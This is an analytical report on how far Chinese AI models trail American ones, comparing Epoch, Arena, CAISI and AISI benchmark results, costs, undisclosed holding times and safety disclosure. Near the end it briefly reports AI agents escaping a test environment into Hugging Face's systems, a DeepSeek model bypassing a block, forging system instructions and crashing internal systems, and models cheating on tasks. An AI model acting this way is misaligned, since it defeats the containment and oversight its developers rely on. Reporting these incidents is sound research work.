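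But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, as Ahmed notes. K3 scored 60 in August, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in November. On Arena, however, K3.1 Pro was level with K3 for text and slightly ahead of it for front-end coding, so most of the drop must come from the new method. Harder tests would lower everyone's scores and could also spread the models further apart. Separating the two effects would require scoring August's models with November's method.

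Arena offers a rough check because its users kept doing the same task, choosing the better answer. The American lead grew there too, mostly in coding. In web development, the top score, held by an American model both times, rose by 131 points, from 1,691 in August to 1,822 in late November. The best Chinese score rose by 78 points, from K3's in August to Qwen4 Max's in November. K3's score fell by only 16 points, but it dropped from second place to 23rd as stronger models arrived, some of them Chinese. At these scores, the leading American model would have won about 52% of votes against its best Chinese rival in August and about 60% in November.

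The text list changed far less. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows that K3 had 1,488 points in both early October and late November, while the leader's score rose from 1,525 to 1,527. K3 still dropped from 16th to 22nd, but only because other models joined the list above it.

So American releases in the autumn widened the gap, but by much less than the Artificial Analysis scores suggest at first sight. Ahmed's figure of up to nine months also needs care. Ahmed describes an Epoch comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 as a general gap, but it is probably the cybersecurity comparison in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. The British government's AISI found a similar cyber lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

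### The dispute over whether China "has caught up"

The China analyst Ryan Fedasiuk has said that "China has caught up", and others have said much the same. In late June David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". The word "available" excluded Fable 5, which was switched off at the time.

Epoch's figures are hard to reconcile with this. No Chinese model has ever held the top place on the ECI. K3 was about five points behind the leader at its launch, while R1 had been about three points behind at its own launch 18 months earlier. Chinese developers improved by almost 18 points in that time, which is a large gain, but American developers improved by about 20. Chinese developers kept pace, which is impressive given the difference in resources, but they did not narrow the gap.

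Qian reads the ECI in the same way and thinks the belief that China is catching up has more to do with psychology. Qian thinks many people are "still living in the DeepSeek shock", so they see that China is behind on benchmarks but worry that the benchmarks have missed some hidden advantage. The index supports Qian's main point, but Qian's summary of it, "nowhere close to catching up", is too strong for the summer of 2026. The uncertainty ranges for K3 and Fable 5 overlapped slightly, and K3 ranked near the top in web development.

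The better argument for Fedasiuk's side is that a lag of a few months may no longer offer much protection. In a joint investigation published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

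The example shows that something dangerous can become freely downloadable within five months. Five months is an ordinary lag by Epoch's estimates, so the example doesn't show that China has caught up. People who say that China has caught up often seem to mean that dangerous things can soon become freely downloadable, and it would be clearer to say so.

### What use and price can prove

Millions of people and companies also compare models by choosing which ones to use. In early July the Chinese model GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. GLM-5.2 costs roughly a sixth as much as the leading closed American models, according to Geo News.

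OpenRouter attracts developers who like to shop around, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Some experts told Geo News that the restrictions on Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2. Developers who switched for that reason wanted a model they could rely on having, so their choice is weak evidence of which model was better.

Other figures show that people use open models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.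 The comparison is a bit unfair to OpenAI, because the dates are months apart and OpenAI's figure excludes ChatGPT.

Some well-known American companies build on Chinese models. The House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The committees also found that much of this use is hard to track, since anyone can download, modify and rename a model. Published figures could therefore be much too low.

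Surveys of overall AI use don't help settle who is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three. In July 2024 the software company SAS found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones. In March 2025 the consultancy McKinsey found almost no difference, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, but only 15.4% of working-age Chinese. China still had 2.6 times as many users on Microsoft's figures, because its population is much larger.

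The surveys differ partly because some count organisations, which qualify as users if a few employees try a chatbot, while Microsoft counted individuals. None of them measures how good a country's models are. Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers, for example, adds to American adoption of AI but is also a success for a Chinese model.

A company's choice of a cheap model shows that the model is good enough for the job, but not how much better the alternatives are. A company that needs to sort customer complaints, for example, will probably take the cheapest model that does this reliably, because paying more for a better one would waste money.

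The price difference is also smaller than it first appears. Hindustan Times put GLM-5.2 at less than a tenth of the price of Claude Fable 5. Cost per task is a better guide, because a cheap model can use more tokens to finish the same job. In the Artificial Analysis tests, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34, about three and a half times as much. A low price also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is efficient. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with state help.

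Customers' willingness to pay more for American models is also evidence of a US lead. By August Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues, even though its customers could have downloaded a Chinese model for free. Many presumably found Claude better enough to justify the price. Others will have had different reasons, such as worries about data security, which Geo News says have kept banks and other regulated businesses away from Chinese models.

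Comparing models at equal prices would be more informative, and that recently became possible. In late November Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon, the same prices Moonshot charged for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Carbon led Kimi by 44 points on Arena's text leaderboard and by 86 in front-end coding. Price was probably Kimi's main attraction if developers now leave it, but if they keep choosing it, they must value something that Arena's voters don't see.

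## What government testers found

Two governments test Chinese models themselves. The United States does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Britain through the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both agencies write some of their own tasks and can keep them secret so developers can't train on them. They have also tested American models with safety filters switched off, which shows more of what the models can do. CAISI's obvious drawback is that it is part of the government of one of the two countries it compares.

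### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek released V4, CAISI published the results of its test of the V4 Pro model. CAISI found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and was about eight months behind the best American ones.

CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. On multi-step tasks, such as repairing software, CAISI gave every model the same simple harness and the same token limit.

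| Field | Benchmark | Public tasks? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | No | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
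| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | No | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Yes | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All fields | Combined score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

V4's cybersecurity score is an estimate because CAISI has results for only some of the 285 challenges in that benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems with the test.

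V4 was never more than three points behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it was 34 points behind on PortBench. Each PortBench task has the model rewrite a working program in a different programming language, and the score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. V4 was about as far behind on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning problems, where it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as V4.

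### How the scores become a lag of eight months

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, as Epoch AI does, but in a simpler version that gives each task a difficulty and no slope. The chance that a model solves a task is:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI reports a model's ability on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, and an extra 400 multiplies them by about ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

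V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 13. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 13 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. If V4 solves a harder task only one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 59% of the time.

A factor of 13 fits the scores in the table quite well, though it may seem too large. If V4 solved half of a benchmark's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it would average 50%. With 13 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve the easy half 99% of the time and the hard half 59% of the time, for an average of 79%. That 29-point gap is close to the real one on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Averages understate the better model's advantage on hard tasks because easy tasks leave it little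 room to improve.

CAISI converted the gap from points to months by finding an American model at V4's level, GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, American models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4's margin of error of 28 points either way adds only about two weeks of uncertainty to the lag.

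The choice of tests matters much more. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, counts as much as all the mathematics tests together. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old, four times and lost once, by one point. The same table therefore gives a lag of under three months or of about eight, depending on which rows one counts.

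A single score can hide a model's uneven performance. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than V4 overall but did worse in mathematics, and the eight-month figure is an average across fields in which V4's position varies widely.

### Why V4 did well on some tests and badly on others

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4, deliberately or not, on material from public benchmarks. CAISI's software results seem to support this. V4 was only seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, but 34 points behind on PortBench, whose tasks are "held-out", meaning CAISI keeps them private.

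However, American models show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench, a swing of 23 points between two American models, compared with 27 for V4. Either Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 mini have the same problem as DeepSeek's V4, or the two benchmarks measure rather different skills.

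V4's largest deficit, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of security puzzles that CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes as public. If V4's good scores elsewhere were mainly due to familiarity with public tasks, it should have scored well on this benchmark too.

The difficulty of the tests explains more of V4's near parity in mathematics. The three tests contain advanced high-school problems, and the strongest models now solve nearly all of them. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is about one problem. On the much harder FrontierMath, even the later Kimi K3 trailed an older American model. V4 does nearly match the American models on the three high-school-level tests, but the best models can now solve harder problems.

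Familiarity probably still plays some part. Håvard Tveit Ihle's comparison of public and private tests supports this and covers more models than CAISI's. There is also direct evidence of memorisation in GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, which the security research company Irregular had look for flaws in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The test's instructions allowed this, but the model may do worse on software it has never seen. Without the same figure for American models, nobody can tell how much memorisation affects the gap between the countries. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, could also produce uneven results.

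Held-out tests are still the better evidence, because they rule out one cause of misleadingly high scores, which is training on the test questions. But the increase from 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified to 34 on PortBench doesn't measure how much DeepSeek gained from public benchmarks.

### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report for V4 estimated that the model was about three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI's own tests put it eight months behind, which is two to five months more than DeepSeek's estimate. CAISI compared its result with the benchmark scores in DeepSeek's report rather than with that estimate. It said the scores would make V4 about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, so the difference by that comparison is six months.

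DeepSeek and CAISI each chose which tests to report. DeepSeek had customers to attract, and CAISI's comparison chart deliberately shows benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out, on which V4 does worse. I find CAISI's figure more convincing for general ability because it covers work that takes many steps and tasks that nobody could have practised. For someone who mostly wants answers to science and mathematics questions, DeepSeek's estimate may be more accurate, and may even understate V4's ability.

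Z.ai made a stronger claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

The split between answering questions and doing long tasks appeared before V4. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on SMT 2025, against GPT-5's 92%, and 89% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-5's 90%. But on Cybench, a set of security challenges, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 74%. Even gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored 50%.

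CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two scored the same on Cybench, a security test. "Modest" slightly understates some of the other results, such as a rise from 37% to 51% on CVE-Bench, another security test. CAISI didn't estimate how many months K2 Thinking was behind US models. It said the model still scored below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on security and software tasks, and both were already several months old.

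GLM-5.2 came out two months after V4, and CAISI judged its general ability to be about equal to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. V4's lag was eight months, and some of the apparent improvement is probably real. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, against an estimated 32% for V4. But on PortBench it scored 42% against V4's 44%, a difference well within the margin of error.

CAISI had also changed its tests. The July report on GLM-5.2 has no results for ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and adds ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 did badly on ExploitBench too, scoring 21% against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, so the change didn't simply make the tests easier for Chinese models. But the lags of eight and six months come from different sets of tests, so the two-month difference is weak evidence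 that China was catching up.

Even the mathematics results depended on the set-up. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with instructions that Z.ai had published for setting out an answer. Without them, its mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10%, more than GPT-5.5's lead on those tests.

### The British estimate for cybersecurity

The British institute has published its own measurements of the lag only for cybersecurity. It compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than countries, but both open models it tested, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, were Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. An earlier AISI report used outside data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months between open and closed models.

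The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One has 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for a technically minded beginner to work that normally requires more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind is a "cyber range", a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at cybersecurity even when it was new. V4's lag on the range must therefore be longer than the headline figure of four to seven months.

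AISI gives less weight to the ranges, since it has fewer of them. When an attack stalls, it also can't tell whether the model lacked the security skills for the next step or lost track of a long task. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills on different tasks and also found it similar to Opus 4.6. Because both institutes found a lag of about four months on short tasks, that estimate is one of the better-supported ones for any Chinese model.

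### The joint test of Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3

In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot had published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from ExploitBench and the range The Last Ones. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of ten.

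On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The scores include credit for partial progress, so they don't show how often a model reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the attacked program does. K3 reached it in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and gave no lag in months. K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run company. The American models ran with their outer layer of safeguards off, so the comparison is fair for ability but doesn't reflect what an ordinary customer can use.

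CAISI published a test of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, again limited to cybersecurity, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model yet for cybersecurity and about four months behind leading American systems, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

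Anthropic's own results fit that lag. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had revealed four months before GLM-5.3 came out. But the best models had improved by then. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The result confirms rapid progress at Zhipu, but it doesn't measure the gap with American models because the comparison is with an older Chinese model.

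### Whether CAISI's position biases its results

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, because CAISI's parent department runs the export controls on chips for China, and in 2025 CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek under a headline about "shortcomings and risks". That evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The later report on K2 Thinking also measured how often the model repeated Chinese government talking points, which a commercial tester would be less likely to do. The model repeated them about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

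It is less clear which way a political agenda would push the lag. A long lag suggests that American companies and export controls are doing well, but a short one is more useful to officials who want tighter controls. The best check is to compare CAISI's figures with those of a tester outside government:

| Chinese model and field | CAISI's lag | Epoch AI's lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months | 8.5 to 10.4 months |
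| GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months | 6.9 to 8.3 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | About 4 months | 6 to 7 months |

In each comparison, CAISI estimates a shorter lag than Epoch or Barry does. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because Epoch uses different benchmarks and a different way of counting, and Barry compared open models with closed ones to estimate the lag in cybersecurity. Still, if CAISI were exaggerating China's lag, it probably wouldn't keep producing the shorter estimate.

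The Decoder complains more specifically that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, whereas the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has stayed roughly constant. The chart may make the gap appear to widen, but in the text CAISI claims only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

### Secret tasks, chosen benchmarks and equal allowances

Keeping test tasks secret prevents cheating, but it also stops outsiders from rerunning PortBench or looking for mistakes in its scoring. As of May, CAISI had not published a detailed description of the benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 is less of a concern because a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote it. V4 would look a good deal better without these two benchmarks, so a fair amount of the eight-month lag depends on tasks that the public can't check for itself.

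CAISI has been accused of picking benchmarks that make Chinese models look bad. It responds that it fixed its overall set of tests in advance, which prevents it from running 30 tests and publishing only the nine that make China look worst. It could still have chosen fields in which Chinese models were already known to be weak, but any serious tester would include cybersecurity and software because they are such important uses of AI.

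A badly installed model would also score too low. To check for this, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result as DeepSeek. For GLM-5.2, it repeated two of Z.ai's tests. The check is useful, but GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, so a matching score doesn't rule out a problem with the harness that the model needs for PortBench or the security puzzles.

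CAISI gave every model the same token allowance, counting some kinds of tokens more than others. That isn't neutral either, because V4's tokens cost far less than those of the largest American models. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on the British range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4. A customer with a fixed budget could therefore let V4 try many more times. Whether that would help depends on why V4 fails, and CAISI's results don't show how it does with a larger allowance.

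### What the cost comparison leaves out

The criticism is strongest on CAISI's cost comparison. CAISI discarded American models that performed much worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the two models on seven benchmarks, counting only the tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. V4 costs more for new input, at $1.74 per million tokens against $0.75, but less for output, at $3.48 against $4.50, so the cheaper choice depends on the task.

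In the British comparison, by contrast, V4 matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short security tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

AISI's figures are useful to someone who already pays for Claude. But CAISI's comparison is better for judging whether China has a cost advantage at a given level of ability, because a buyer who wants that level would look for the cheapest American model that offers it. On this measure V4's advantage was modest. A week after V4's release, OpenAI already had a small, cheap model whose combined score was only 51 points below V4's.

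## What the two sides do not disclose

Most estimates of China's lag rely on the models companies have released and what they have published about them, although governments sometimes test a model that is not on general sale, as CAISI did with Mythos Preview. American and Chinese developers keep different things private, which affects the estimates in different ways.

### Weights, data and chips

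The leading American developers sell access to their models and keep most of the rest to themselves. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023 with its technical report on GPT-4, which gave test scores but no model size, hardware, training compute or description of the training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the training compute of leading American models.

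Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which reveal much of a model's design, including its size. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now releases the weights of some flagship models.

Companies on both sides seldom publish their training data, their total compute or a list of their chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek did give a training cost of about $6 million for the model that shocked the United States in January 2025. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so the cost of one training run is a poor guide to how much compute a company has. DeepSeek has not said in detail which chips it used for V4 Pro, according to the website Agent Phenomenology.

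Chip holdings are just as unclear. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says only that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are "believed" to have large stockpiles of Nvidia's advanced chips. Companies have little reason to list chips that they rent abroad or that smugglers brought in, and state funding is often as hard to trace. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* used both the supply of chips and the demand for them to estimate China's total at the equivalent of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.

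These undisclosed details affect the explanation for the lag, and therefore the forecast, but not the measured lag itself, which is based on test scores. If Chinese developers have more chips than outsiders think, their training methods are less efficient than they look. If they have fewer, their methods are more efficient, and more chips could help them catch up quickly. National totals can't settle this. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues convincingly that the important question is how much compute China can concentrate in a single laboratory, but companies are less likely to publish that figure than any other.

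Secrecy about training data affects the measured lag, because outsiders cannot check whether a model was trained on a public benchmark's questions. Chinese models' weaker results on private tests suggest that the measured lag is somewhat too short.

### How unreleased models change the lag

Most published lags compare release dates, although a developer may have a working model long before releasing it. Call the time between finishing a model and releasing it the holding time. For an American model and a Chinese model of equal ability, the correction is simple:

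true lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in August. The public lag is four months, but the Chinese company reached that level seven months after the American one.

Companies can hold a finished model for months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese companies delayed releases by three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. If a Chinese model waited that long and matched GPT-4, the gap between when the two models were finished would be only one to four months longer than the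 gap between their releases.

In 2026 the adjustment could be much larger. On 8 July, about three months after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, only trusted American organisations could use Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, on 14 August. The lag between these two models depends on when one starts counting:

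| Starting point | GLM-5.3's lag at launch |
|---|---|
| The public can use Mythos (after 8 July) | Five weeks at most |
| Anthropic reveals Mythos Preview (April) | About 4 months |
| Anthropic has the model, if two months before revealing it | About 6 months |
| Anthropic has the model, if seven months before, as with GPT-4 | About 11 months |

The last two rows are illustrations because they assume a holding time. They also ignore the time Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before launching it, which would shorten the lag. Still, Anthropic must have had a working model before announcing it, so four months is probably too short unless Z.ai held its own model for just as long.

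Not every published lag needs several months added, because Epoch's index and CAISI's tests already include Mythos Preview, an important model that most people couldn't use. They still leave out the time before a model is announced, and any model that a company never announces.

Holding models back may also slow Chinese progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers learn from each American release by training on its outputs and copying methods that have already worked. If American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap might then stay the same or grow. But the public lag would probably shrink at first, because Chinese companies would keep releasing models while the Americans waited.

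### Whether China could be hiding a better model

A hidden Chinese model would make the public lag longer than the true one. Reports from July suggest this is a real possibility. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models. The talks covered unreleased models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, but the officials had not decided anything.

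No general ban followed that summer, and Moonshot and Z.ai still published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee wrote only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restrictions. If Beijing imposed them, a model could be in wide use inside China while foreign testers had no legal way to try it. Foreign estimates of the lag would then grow every month, even if Chinese developers were keeping pace.

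Chinese companies are unlikely to have a secret model better than the best American ones. Hindustan Times reports that start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money, so hiding their best work would make fundraising harder. Their leaders also don't talk as if they were ahead. In June, after Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won’t take that long", which implies that no Chinese company had matched it yet.

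Alibaba and ByteDance are better placed to keep a strong model secret, because they have other income and first claim on the best Chinese-made chips. But to build one, they would have had to overcome a severe shortage of compute without anyone noticing. It is quite plausible that they have a hidden model a few months ahead of their public ones, and American companies have such models too.

### Safety tests and incidents

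Companies also decide whether to publish safety test results. In October 2026, Reuters reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results available by launch, and the researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

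Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a specific finding about a named model, such as how often it produced harmful output or how easily users could get around its safeguards. The firm did not count general statements that a company had tested a model. It also did not apply a flagship model's results to its smaller versions, so a company that published results for its flagship but not for its nine smaller versions would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, partly because companies name and count versions differently.

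SemiAnalysis also stressed that the lack of published results does not prove that companies ran no tests. Chinese companies probably test in private. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that registering an AI product with the state requires a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, and that companies have made more than 6,000 filings. But Sheehan says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content, so the filings are weak evidence that anyone tested whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

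The count has no equivalent for American companies, so it can't show how much more they disclose than Chinese companies do. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches. Poor safety practice also doesn't seem to be specific to China. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the three companies with failing grades were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

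SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This finding is more useful for measuring the gap than the 3.6%, because such tests measure what a model can do as well as how safe it is. Without them, foreign governments depend heavily on their own tests to learn how dangerous a new Chinese model is, and they may not be able to start testing until the model is released.

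Incidents are even harder to track. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure either. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI published its own account.

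Some Chinese companies reveal a fair amount in their technical papers. DeepSeek reported that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub despite a block, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. MiniMax has written openly about models that cheat on tasks, but not about whether they tried to leave their test environments. Government rules can stop a company from publishing information it used to share. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases.

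### What procurement records show about military AI

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the purchasing requests of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests using keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves.

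The PLA asked for systems to detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite communications, and make and detect deepfakes. One request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for help with decisions, which Probasco and colleagues link to the PLA's doubts about its own officers. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was trying many ideas and expected some to fail.

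The requests show what the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked or whether the PLA adopted it. Their collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. The PLA published the requests partly to attract commercial companies it had not worked with before, so projects for its traditional suppliers are probably under-represented. Other researchers can't easily check the work, because the documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

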